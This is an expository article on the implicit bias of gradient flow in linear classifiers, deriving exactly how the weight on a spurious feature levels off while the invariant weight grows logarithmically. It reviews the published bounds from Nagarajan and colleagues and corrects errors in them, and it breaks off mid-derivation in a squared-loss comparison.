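# Spurious-feature reliance in linear classifiers trained by gradient flow on exponential loss

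## What are invariant and spurious features, and what is being trained?

A classifier that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels can use the shape of the animal and the ground under it. The shape always gives the right answer, and the colour of the ground usually does because most cows in ordinary photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. But the colour of the ground is misleading when a cow is photographed on a beach. The shape is an *invariant feature*, meaning an input feature whose relation to the label is the same in training and at test. The ground is a *spurious feature*, meaning one that agrees with the label in training but need not do so at test. Some papers call invariant features "core" or "stable".

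The simplest mathematical version of this situation has one weight on the invariant feature and one on the spurious feature. If gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) trains both weights on the exponential loss, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong in training, the spurious weight levels off while the invariant weight grows without bound. The ratio of spurious to invariant weight therefore goes to zero, but only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so after any realistic amount of training the classifier still depends partly on the spurious feature. The inverse ratio, invariant to spurious, goes to infinity, though people sometimes mistakenly say it goes to zero.

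### What makes a feature spurious

The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues. Some later papers credit the example to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, which has cows but no camels. It shows the labels that a commercial service gave to three photographs. The service recognised a cow on an Alpine pasture; for two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues also measured the problem on camera-trap images of wild animals. A network of that time misclassified 19% of the images from camera locations in its training data and 41% of those from new locations. (Lighting changes with the location too, so the gap is not purely an effect of background.)

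Calling a feature spurious is partly a prediction, which a single pooled training set is not enough to check. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They test for this by comparing *environments*, which are datasets gathered in different places or conditions. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, which is a reason to distrust it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by requiring that the environment add no information about the label once we know the invariant feature, but that it still add some when we know only the spurious feature.

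*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) instead defines invariant features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all the environments that might occur, and spurious features as the rest. The two definitions agree for the small dataset described below.

A spurious feature is also called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced *shortcut learning* as a common name for failures caused by relying on such features. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It brings together work that had used older names such as "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect". One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that had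 learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector could predict pneumonia reasonably well, but not on scans from new hospitals.

### The classifier, the loss and the training rule

A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

h(x) = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp · x_sp

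Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier predicts the sign of h(x). The *margin* of a point is y · h(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Multiplying both weights by ten changes every margin but no prediction, so the size of the spurious weight means little by itself, and the useful quantity is the weight ratio w_sp/w_inv.

The weight ratio w_sp/w_inv determines how large a misleading spurious feature must be to flip a prediction. Suppose a test point has an invariant feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size z that points toward the wrong label. Its margin is w_inv − z · w_sp, which is negative once z exceeds w_inv/w_sp. At a weight ratio of 0.2, the spurious feature must be more than five times as large as the invariant one to flip the prediction.

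The standard way to choose the weights is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the pooled training data. This average does not distinguish correlations that will hold in the test data from those that will not. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this as the core vulnerability of ERM, which assumes that test data follow the same distribution as training data.

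The *exponential loss* of a point with margin m is exp(−m), and the *logistic loss*, which is much more common in practice, is ln(1 + exp(−m)). They differ greatly on badly misclassified points (at a margin of −5 the exponential loss is about 148 and the logistic loss about 5) but are nearly equal on points classified correctly by a wide margin (at +5 both are about 0.0067). Late in training on separable data, where some linear classifier gets every training point right, all the margins are large, so results for one loss tend to carry over to the other. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on such data drives the norm of the weights to infinity, because neither loss ever reaches zero and larger weights always reduce it a little further.

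Gradient descent with step size s updates the weights by w(k+1) = w(k) − s · ∇L(w(k)), where L is the average loss and ∇L its gradient. As s shrinks to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path that obeys the differential equation

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

and this is *gradient flow*. The correspondence, as *Learning Gradient Flow* (2026) sets it out, is that step k falls at time t = sk. A million steps of size 0.001 amount to t = 1,000.

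Gradient flow is easier to solve than gradient descent, but it only approximates it. For least-squares regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) bounds the gap between the two. For a fixed training time, the bound shrinks at least in proportion to the step size, but it grows exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for very long training. Soudry and colleagues proved their results for descent with finite steps, so the direction in which the weights finally settle does not depend on the approximation.

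### The four-point dataset

Nagarajan and colleagues reduce the cow-and-camel problem to two numbers per photograph. The invariant feature equals the label, x_inv = y. The spurious feature x_sp equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. Here B > 0 is the feature's scale, and p, the agreement rate, is at least 0.5 and less than 1. This gives four possible points, and if cows and camels are equally common, their shares are as follows.

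| Photograph | y | x_inv | x_sp | Share of the data | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | p/2 | majority |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −B | p/2 | majority |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −B | (1−p)/2 | minority |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +B | (1−p)/2 | minority |

The *majority group* contains the points where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the *minority group* contains the points where it disagrees. At p = 0.5 the groups are the same size, and the ground carries no information about the animal. The definition excludes p = 1 because the minority group would then be empty and no training point would distinguish the two features.

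Every majority point has the margin w_inv + B · w_sp, and every minority point has the margin w_inv − B · w_sp. The average exponential loss is therefore

L = p · exp(−(w_inv + B · w_sp)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(w_inv − B · w_sp))

The balance between cows and camels has dropped out. Only p and B remain.

### Why any reliance on the spurious feature is a puzzle

It is not obvious that a classifier should put any lasting weight on the ground when the shape always predicts the label correctly. Explanations offered before 2020 apply to harder problems than this one.

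One family of explanations for spurious-feature reliance assumes that the invariant feature is noisy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, consider a feature that gives the right label, say, 95% of the time, alongside many features that each correlate weakly with the label but together predict it more than 99% of the time. A classifier must use the weak features to reach the highest accuracy. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, ran simulations in which the noise variance was 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious features. In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the least-squares solution gives the spurious variable a coefficient of 10/11 and the invariant variable 1/11 when the noise variance is 10. In all three examples, the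 spurious feature supplies information that the invariant feature lacks, so using it is the right response to the training data. This explanation does not apply when the invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, is enough to determine the label.

Other researchers attribute reliance on spurious features to their simplicity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly, but one needs only a straight boundary while the others need a boundary of several pieces. They found that networks used only the feature that needs a straight boundary. This account is still popular. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, note that researchers often attribute shortcut learning to the relative simplicity of spurious features, and Nishikawa-Toomey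 and colleagues describe spurious features as simpler to learn almost by definition. The account does not apply to the four-point dataset, because each feature there is a single number and a straight boundary on the invariant feature already classifies every point correctly.

To exclude such explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues considered only what they call "easy-to-learn" tasks. These satisfy five constraints, each of which rules out a less interesting cause of failure. Several of their examples involve the *max-margin classifier*, the separating classifier of least norm that gives every training point a margin of at least 1.

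1. The invariant feature is fully predictive: the best worst-case classifier, which uses nothing else, makes no errors in any environment. This excludes the noisy-feature explanations above.
2. The invariant feature has the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise the test points might simply be harder. Suppose that the true boundary lies at −0.5 and that the training points sit at ±2 and ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, and a positive test point at −0.4 lands on the wrong side of it without any help from a spurious feature.
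3. Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant one. Knowing that a picture shows a camel, we learn nothing about its exact shape from the background. If instead the two features always summed to +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the max-margin boundary would run parallel to those two lines and so give both features equal weight, even though the spurious feature was unreliable taken alone.
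4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes only the values +B and −B in training. This excludes failures that arise from a large collection of spurious features, whose sum can classify every training point correctly although each is often wrong, and failures that depend on a carefully constructed continuous feature.
5. The input presents the two features as separate coordinates (a rotation of them would do no harm). Suppose that the classifier saw x_inv and x_inv + x_sp instead, with x_inv = y and x_sp = ±0.5. The second coordinate would always have the correct sign, and the max-margin classifier would use it. Working the example through gives weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which leaves a weight of 0.4 on x_sp whatever the agreement rate.

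The second constraint is the least realistic, as its authors concede, because the mix of cow breeds surely differs between countries. They accept it because making a classifier fail is easier without it. That reasoning seems sound for showing that classifiers fail, since noise or tangled inputs can't explain a failure on an easy task. But success on an easy task is weak evidence of success on harder ones, where violating any one of the constraints can itself cause failure.

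The four-point dataset meets all five constraints if only the spurious feature shifts at test time, and the theory seems to predict no failure on it. A max-margin classifier needs w_inv + B · w_sp ≥ 1 for the majority and w_inv − B · w_sp ≥ 1 for the minority. Adding the two conditions gives w_inv ≥ 1, so the least-norm solution is w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0 for every p below 1. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, so w_sp, the weight on the ground, should become negligible.

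Nagarajan and colleagues still found reliance on the spurious feature in two experiments. The first used images of handwritten digits, with the first five digits in one class and the last five in the other. They converted each image into enough random features to make the classes linearly separable, and appended a two-valued "background colour". At test time they completely reversed the relation between colour and label. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell progressively as they raised the rate at which colour and label agreed in training from 0.5 to 1. In this experiment the max-margin classifier itself uses the colour. They trace this to a *geometric skew*, in which the invariant features separate the small minority group more easily than they separate the whole dataset.

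The other experiment used the four-point dataset, with 2,048 training points, B = 1, logistic loss and a step size of 0.001. The max-margin classifier for this dataset puts no weight on the spurious feature, yet under gradient descent the spurious share of the weight vector, w_sp/√(w_inv² + w_sp²), appeared to stall, at a higher level for larger p. The cause here is a *statistical skew*, meaning that the majority group outnumbers the minority. The stall is only apparent, because gradient flow on the exponential loss has an exact solution for these four points in which the share keeps falling, though extremely slowly.

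## Which weight ratio goes to zero, and how fast?

The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight, w_sp/w_inv, goes to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues solve gradient flow exactly on the four-point dataset for a spurious feature of size B = 1 and weights that start at zero. The solution takes a few lines and gives both the limit and the rate of convergence.

### The exact solution

With B = 1, the average exponential loss is

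L = p · exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

Under gradient flow the two weights then obey

dw_inv/dt = p · exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

dw_sp/dt = p · exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) − (1 − p) · exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

Both weights appear in both equations, which makes them awkward to solve as they stand. Adding the equations cancels the last term, and subtracting them cancels the first. Write a = w_inv + w_sp, the margin of every majority point, and b = w_inv − w_sp, the margin of every minority point. Then

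da/dt = 2p · exp(−a)

db/dt = 2(1 − p) · exp(−b)

Each equation now has a single unknown. Multiplying the first by exp(a) turns its left side into the derivative of exp(a), so exp(a) grows at the constant rate 2p. It starts at exp(0) = 1, which gives exp(a) = 1 + 2pt. The same steps work for b, and taking logarithms gives

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The invariant weight is half the sum of these two logarithms and the spurious weight is half their difference. The halves cancel in the ratio:

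w_sp/w_inv = (a − b) / (a + b)

At t = 0 both weights are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Just afterwards, ln(1 + x) is nearly x, so the ratio is nearly (2p − 2(1 − p))/2, or 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the ratio starts near 0.8.

From there the ratio falls at every moment, because a always grows by a smaller percentage than b. Both margins have the form ln(1 + u), with u = 2pt for the majority margin a and u = 2(1 − p)t for the minority margin b. The percentage growth rate of each is u/(t(1 + u) ln(1 + u)). At any given t, this rate is smaller for larger u, and the majority has the larger u.

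Late in training the 1 inside each logarithm hardly matters. The difference of the logarithms tends to ln(2pt) − ln(2(1 − p)t), in which t cancels, so the spurious weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the *half log-odds* of the spurious feature being right. Nothing cancels in the sum, and the invariant weight approaches ln t + ln(2√(p(1 − p))), which has no upper limit. For large t, then,

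w_sp/w_inv ≈ ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 ln t)

The inverse ratio, w_inv/w_sp, is about 2 ln t / ln(p/(1 − p)) and goes to infinity. If it went to zero, the classifier's predictions would eventually depend only on the ground and not on the animal's shape.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, also put the spurious weight in the numerator. They prove that their ratio is positive at any finite time and goes to zero as training time goes to infinity. Their result allows nonzero starting weights. In the exact solution, these only replace the 1 in each logarithm with the initial value of exp(a) or exp(b), which becomes negligible as t grows.

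### How long the decay takes

The values below come from the exact solution with p = 0.9, where the half log-odds is 1.10. The second column converts training time into gradient descent steps of size 0.001, the step size Nagarajan and colleagues used in their four-point experiment.

| Time t | Steps of 0.001 | w_inv | w_sp | w_sp/w_inv | w_inv/w_sp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
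| 10 | 10,000 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | 12.1 |
| about 10^48 | about 10^51 | 109.9 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 100 |

By t = 100, the spurious weight has reached 98% of its final value. After that, the ratio falls almost entirely because the invariant weight grows, and this growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow. Going from a million steps to a billion only halves the ratio. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10^51 steps, far more than any computer could run.

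Setting the ratio to a target r and solving for time gives a good approximation when r is small:

t ≈ (p/(1 − p))^(1/(2r)) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

For p = 0.9 and r = 0.1 this is 9^5/0.6, or about 98,000. Halving the target doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the time needed.

This explains the apparent stall in the experiment. Nagarajan and colleagues plotted the spurious share of the weight vector, which is close to the weight ratio once the ratio is small. In a run of a million steps at p = 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.19 during the first half and only from 0.19 to 0.17 during the second, so the second half looks flat on a linear time axis. Training performance gives no reason to continue either, because the loss is about 0.001 at t = 1,000 and the classifier has been right on every training point since the first step.

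The agreement rate makes an enormous difference to these times.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio at the start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Ratio at t = 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Ratio at t = 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Ratio at t = 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.19 |
| Final spurious weight | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Time to reach a ratio of 0.01 | 6.5 × 10^8 | about 10^48 | about 10^100 |

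At p = 0.99, the ratio after a billion steps is still higher than the ratio at p = 0.9 after a million, so raising the minority from 1% of the data to 10% lowers the ratio slightly more than training a thousand times longer. At p = 0.5, the spurious weight stays at zero.

The large-t formula is only a rough approximation at t = 1,000. It gives 0.159 for p = 0.9, where the exact ratio is 0.171, and 0.33 for p = 0.99, where the exact ratio is 0.43. Keeping the constant in the invariant weight changes the denominator to 2 ln(2√(p(1 − p)) · t) and gives 0.172 and 0.434.

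### Finite steps

These results are for gradient flow, while real training takes finite steps. For a small step size, the difference is negligible here. A step of size s adds 2ps · exp(−a) to the majority margin, and expanding the exponential shows that after time t, exp(a) exceeds its value under the flow by about ps · ln(1 + 2pt). With s = 0.001, p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the excess is about 0.007 on a value of 1,801. So the gap does not grow exponentially on this dataset, although the general bound for least squares allows it to.

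The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight also goes to zero under gradient descent with large steps. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) studied logistic regression on linearly separable data, with step sizes that can be large enough for the loss to go up and down during training. They proved that for any constant step size, the weights go to infinity along the max-margin direction, while the component orthogonal to it converges to a fixed vector. On the four-point dataset, the max-margin direction is the invariant axis and the orthogonal component is w_sp, so w_sp converges while the invariant weight grows without bound.

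A short calculation gives the fixed number at which w_sp settles. Late in training, each step moves w_inv by a small factor times p · exp(−w_sp) + (1 − p) · exp(w_sp), and moves w_sp by the same factor times p · exp(−w_sp) − (1 − p) · exp(w_sp). The movements of w_inv add up to infinity. If w_sp settled at a value where the second expression was not zero, its movements would also add up to infinity, so it could not have settled there. It must therefore settle where the second expression is zero, which is again at the half log-odds.

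### The published bounds

Nagarajan and colleagues state their result for the four-point dataset as a pair of bounds, although their proof contains the exact solution. Their Theorem 5, for exponential loss, B = 1 and zero starting weights, is

ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / ln(1 + 3 · max(t, 1)) ≤ w_sp/w_inv ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(1 + 2t)

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/ln t, and both are zero at p = 0.5. For p = 0.9, the exact ratio is 0.171 at t = 1,000, with bounds of 0.106 and 0.289, and 0.083 at t = 1,000,000, with bounds of 0.057 and 0.151. The upper bound tends to twice the exact ratio as t grows. It is uninformative early in training because it equals 2 at t = 1, while the ratio never exceeds 1.

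The printed proof contains several errors, which also appear in the version published at ICLR 2021. Partway through, it drops the factor of one half from both weights. This does not affect the ratio, but it makes the final spurious weight 2.20 for p = 0.9, twice the correct value. (Park and colleagues include the factor in their limit.) The last line of the proof also inverts the argument of the logarithm in the upper bound, giving ln(1/p − 1), which is negative for p above 0.5. The logarithm is correct in the theorem itself.

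The proof of the lower bound contains a more serious error. The two logarithms in the denominator add up to ln(1 + 2t + 4p(1 − p)t²), but the proof has t instead of t² in the last term. With this corrected, the argument yields only ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / (2 ln(1 + t)), which for large t is about half the bound in the theorem.

The stated lower bound is nevertheless true, and the exact solution gives another way to prove it. Let d = 2p − 1 and s = t/(1 + t). The spurious weight is then artanh(ds), where artanh(x) = ½ ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)), and the invariant weight is at most ln(1 + t). Take t ≥ 1, so that s ≥ ½. Because artanh starts at zero and curves upward, artanh(ds) is at least 2s · artanh(d/2), which equals s · ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)). The ratio is therefore at least s · ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / ln(1 + t). The theorem follows if t · ln(1 + 3t) ≥ (1 + t) · ln(1 + t), which holds because the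 two sides are equal at t = 1 and the left side grows faster after that. For t below 1, the ratio is higher than at t = 1, and the bound stays constant.

Park and colleagues bound the invariant weight separately. With a single spurious feature and both weights starting at zero, their bounds reduce to

ln(1 + 2√(p(1 − p)) · t) ≤ w_inv ≤ ln(1 + (p + √(p(1 − p))) · t)

They assume positive starting weights, but their proof also works when the weights start at zero. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000 the bounds are 6.399 and 7.091, and the exact weight is 6.400, so the lower bound is very close. They also conclude that, at a fixed time, the ratio stays above a positive constant divided by ln t as p approaches 1. Their constant is proportional to the initial spurious weight, so it is zero for a classifier that starts from zero. The exact solution gives a much stronger result in that case. As p approaches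 1 at any fixed t, the minority margin ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) goes to zero, the two weights become equal, and the ratio tends to 1.

### Logistic loss

The same change of variables works for logistic loss, which Nagarajan and colleagues used in their experiment. The equation for the majority margin becomes da/dt = 2p/(1 + exp(a)), so a + exp(a) grows at the constant rate 2p. Starting from zero weights,

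a + exp(a) = 1 + 2pt

b + exp(b) = 1 + 2(1 − p)t

These equations define a and b only implicitly. There is no elementary formula for a, but it can be written using the Wright omega function, and a computer can solve either equation quickly. For p = 0.9, the weight ratio again starts at 0.80. It falls to 0.76 at t = 1 (compared with 0.70 under exponential loss), 0.56 at t = 10 (0.46), 0.28 at t = 100 (0.26) and 0.173 at t = 1,000 (0.171). By t = 1,000,000, the ratios under the two losses agree to four decimal places.

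Under logistic loss, the spurious weight can overshoot its limit. At p = 0.9 it reaches 1.14 by t = 100 and then falls back towards 1.10, whereas under exponential loss it rises towards 1.10 without exceeding it.

Theorem 6 gives bounds for logistic loss when t is large enough. The lower bound is the smaller of 1 and ½ ln(2/(3 − 2p)) / ln(t + 1). It is correct but loose: for p = 0.9 and t = 1,000 it gives 0.037, about a fifth of the true ratio. The upper bound appears in print as

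½ ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(0.5t + 1)

This error matters because the expression is negative whenever p is above 0.5, but the ratio is positive. The obvious repair is to invert the fraction inside the logarithm, but that isn't enough when the spurious correlation is strong. At p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000, the implicit solution gives a ratio of 0.188, which exceeds the repaired bound of 0.175.

The remaining error lies in the estimate of the invariant weight, where the proof replaces a quantity that depends on p by 0.5t. For large t the invariant weight is close to ln(2√(p(1 − p)) · t), which is smaller than ln(0.5t) once p exceeds about 0.933. Replacing 0.5t + 1 by √(p(1 − p)) · t gives an upper bound that holds for every p between 0.5 and 1 once t is large enough:

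w_sp/w_inv ≤ ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(√(p(1 − p)) · t)

At p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000 it equals 0.200. With these corrections, the ratio still goes to zero like 1/ln t under either loss, but the theorem underestimates the remaining reliance when the data are strongly correlated.

### What the ratio means for a test point

Suppose that after training, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. Each test point then looks like a minority training point, and its margin under exponential loss is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive for every t above zero. The classifier therefore makes no errors, even at p = 0.99, and an experimenter who tested only complete reversal of the spurious feature would conclude that the classifier ignores the ground.

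Reliance on the spurious feature affects the size of the margin. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, a cow on grass has a margin of 7.50 and a cow on sand has a margin of 5.30. The reliance causes errors only when the spurious feature is misleading and its size at test time, z, is larger than in training and exceeds w_inv/w_sp. For p = 0.9, this threshold rises from 1.4 at t = 1 to about 5.8 at t = 1,000 and 12.1 at t = 1,000,000. At t = 1,000, it is 34 for p = 0.6 and 2.3 for p = 0.99.

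Accuracy therefore changes abruptly in this small model. If the spurious feature always points the wrong way at test time, accuracy is 100% for every z below the threshold and 0% for every z above it. If it points the wrong way half the time, accuracy drops from 100% to 50% at the same threshold.

Weakening the invariant feature has the same effect as enlarging the spurious one. If a fence hides most of the cow, the invariant feature might shrink from 1 to 0.15 while the ground feature keeps its usual size. With p = 0.9, the classifier at t = 1,000 then classifies the image by the ground, because 0.15 is below the weight ratio of 0.17. By t = 1,000,000 the ratio has fallen to 0.083, and the classifier gets the same cow right. This shift breaks the requirement that the invariant feature keep the same distribution everywhere, but partly hidden animals are common in real photographs, and for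 them a ratio of 0.17 may well matter more than in the idealised dataset.

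## Why does the invariant weight outgrow the spurious one?

The two groups of training points pull the spurious weight in opposite directions, and after a while the pulls almost cancel. Both groups pull the invariant weight upward, so it keeps growing.

### The first step

For a spurious feature of any size B, write M for the majority group's contribution to the average loss and m for the minority's:

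M = p · exp(−(w_inv + B · w_sp))

m = (1 − p) · exp(−(w_inv − B · w_sp))

Gradient flow on the exponential loss then takes a compact form:

dw_inv/dt = M + m

dw_sp/dt = B · (M − m)

At zero weights every point has a loss of 1, so M = p and m = 1 − p, and the weights first move in the direction (1, (2p − 1)B). This is the average of yx, the label times the feature vector, over the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues call this first move the "(mis)step" in which gradient descent absorbs the spurious correlation. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, it gives the starting ratio of 0.8. The average reflects only how often each feature agrees with the label, so the invariant feature, which always agrees, has only a modest lead over the spurious feature, which agrees 90% of the time.

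The choice of loss makes no difference while the weights are zero, because all points then have the same margin and any loss that depends only on the margin gives them equal influence.

### How the two pulls come to balance

As soon as the spurious weight is positive, majority points have larger margins than minority points, and their losses shrink faster. For B = 1, the exact solution gives M = p/(1 + 2pt) and m = (1 − p)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t). With p = 0.9:

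| Time t | M (majority) | m (minority) | Pull on w_inv (M + m) | Pull on w_sp (M − m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.083 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0097 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.0010 | 0.0000022 |

Late in training, each group contributes about 1/(2t) to the loss, whatever its size. There are nine majority points for every minority point, but the loss on each minority point is nine times the loss on a majority point.

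The difference between the two contributions is

M − m = (2p − 1) / ((1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t))

which falls like 1/t², while their sum falls like 1/t. Adding up a pull of 1/t² over all later time gives a finite total, so the spurious weight levels off. Adding up a pull of 1/t gives ln t, which has no limit. The sum M + m is also just the average loss, so the invariant weight at any time equals the area under the training-loss curve so far.

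For general B, the pull on the spurious weight is zero when M = m, which happens at

w_sp = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2B)

The spurious weight rises when it is below this balance point, because the majority contributes more there, and falls when it is above, because the minority contributes more. Nagarajan and colleagues use this to prove that a spurious weight starting from zero never crosses the balance point.

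The spurious weight therefore never falls during training, although its share of the weight vector does. This is easy to miss because Nagarajan and colleagues explain informally that later gradients shrink and so need an exponentially long time to "get rid of" the absorbed spurious component. On the four-point dataset, no later gradient removes any of it, as their proof for B = 1 shows. At p = 0.9, the spurious weight reaches half its final value by t = 1.7.

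The same unequal fading appears in analyses of neural networks. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) calculate how fast each group's margin growth slows at the start of training under logistic loss. They find that when both groups slow down, the majority slows down more. For the four points with B = 1, their formulas give initial accelerations of −p²/2 for the majority margin and −(1 − p)²/2 for the minority margin, so at p = 0.9 the majority margin's growth slows 81 times as sharply. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) analyses idealised networks with separate parts for core and spurious features. In both parts, the gradients from correctly classified majority examples contain a vanishing factor.

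### The path of the two weights

Dividing one flow equation by the other removes time and leaves the curve that the two weights trace. For B = 1, the common factor exp(−w_inv) cancels:

dw_sp/dw_inv = (p · exp(−w_sp) − (1 − p) · exp(w_sp)) / (p · exp(−w_sp) + (1 − p) · exp(w_sp))

Let w* = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), the half log-odds. Dividing the top and bottom by √(p(1 − p)) turns p · exp(−w_sp) into exp(w* − w_sp), and (1 − p) · exp(w_sp) into exp(−(w* − w_sp)). The right side is then a hyperbolic tangent:

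dw_sp/dw_inv = tanh(w* − w_sp)

To solve this, let u = w* − w_sp be the distance still to go. Then du/dw_inv = −tanh(u), which means that ln(sinh(u)) falls by 1 for every unit that w_inv gains. At the start u = w*, so

sinh(w* − w_sp) = exp(−w_inv) · sinh(w*)

For p = 0.9, sinh(w*) is 4/3. At t = 10 the invariant weight is 2.02, so the right side is 0.177. The spurious weight is then 0.176 below its limit of 1.10. When the invariant weight reaches 5, this gap is 0.009. The spurious weight therefore approaches its limit quickly as the invariant weight grows.

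The slope of the path starts at tanh(w*) = 2p − 1 and falls throughout training. Since the path starts at the origin, the weight ratio is the average slope so far, which stays above the current slope. At t = 1,000 the slope is 0.002, so training adds almost nothing to the spurious weight for each unit it adds to the invariant weight. The ratio is still 0.17 because the average includes the early part of the path, where the slope was close to 0.8.

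The path equation does not contain t, so changing the step size during training affects how fast the weights move along the curve but not the curve itself, at least while the steps are small. Some remedies speed up the decay in this way.

### Why the limit is half the log-odds

The value ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) was already known from boosting, which builds a strong classifier by adding up many weak ones. The best-known version, AdaBoost, adds one weak classifier at a time and gives more weight to the training points that the sum so far gets wrong. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed that AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss step by step. A weak classifier that outputs +1 or −1 and has error rate e receives the weight ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

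With B = 1, the ground is a weak classifier of this kind with error rate 1 − p, and the formula gives it the half log-odds. Friedman and colleagues also proved that after AdaBoost reweights the training points, the classifier it has just added has a weighted error of exactly 50%. For the ground, this means M = m, so the minority group carries half of the total loss.

The animal's shape, the invariant feature, has an error rate of zero, so the same log-odds formula gives it an infinite weight. The spurious feature is imperfect, so its log-odds are finite, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight must go to zero in the limit.

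Suppose instead that the shape were right only with probability q, and that its errors were independent of the ground's. Friedman and colleagues proved that the minimiser of exponential loss is half the log-odds of the label given all the features. Log-odds from independent evidence add, so the best weights would be ½ ln(q/(1 − q)) for the shape and ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) for the ground. At p = 0.9, the ratio of the ground's weight to the shape's would be 0.48 if the shape were wrong once in a hundred times and 0.16 if it were wrong once in a million, so even a tiny error rate would justify a noticeable weight on the ground.

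When a classifier has trained for a finite time on a perfect feature, we can read its weights as half log-odds. At t = 1,000 and p = 0.9 the invariant weight is 6.40, the half log-odds of a feature that is wrong about once in 362,000 cases. The spurious weight is almost exactly the half log-odds of the spurious feature. The classifier combines shape and ground as an ideal classifier would if the shape had that error rate, although the shape is never wrong in the training data.

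Under logistic loss, the balance point moves during training. If the ground were the classifier's only feature, logistic loss would take its weight to the full log-odds, 2.20 at p = 0.9. As the invariant weight grows, all the margins move into the range where logistic and exponential loss nearly agree, and the balance point falls from 2.20 to 1.10. The small overshoot under logistic loss occurs because the spurious weight can rise past 1.10 while the balance point is still higher, and must then come back down.

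### Why the decay is so slow

The imbalance between the groups is not enough to make the decay logarithmic. Training the same classifier on the same four points with squared loss shows this. The squared loss of a point is ½(y − h(x))², which equals ½(1 − margin)² because y is +1 or −1. With B = 1, the majority margin a and the minority margin b obey

da/dt = 2p · (1 − a)

db/dt = 2(1 − p) · (1 − b)

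Both margins approach 1 exponentially, and half their difference is the spurious weight:

w_sp = ½ (exp(−2(1 − p)t) − exp(−2pt))

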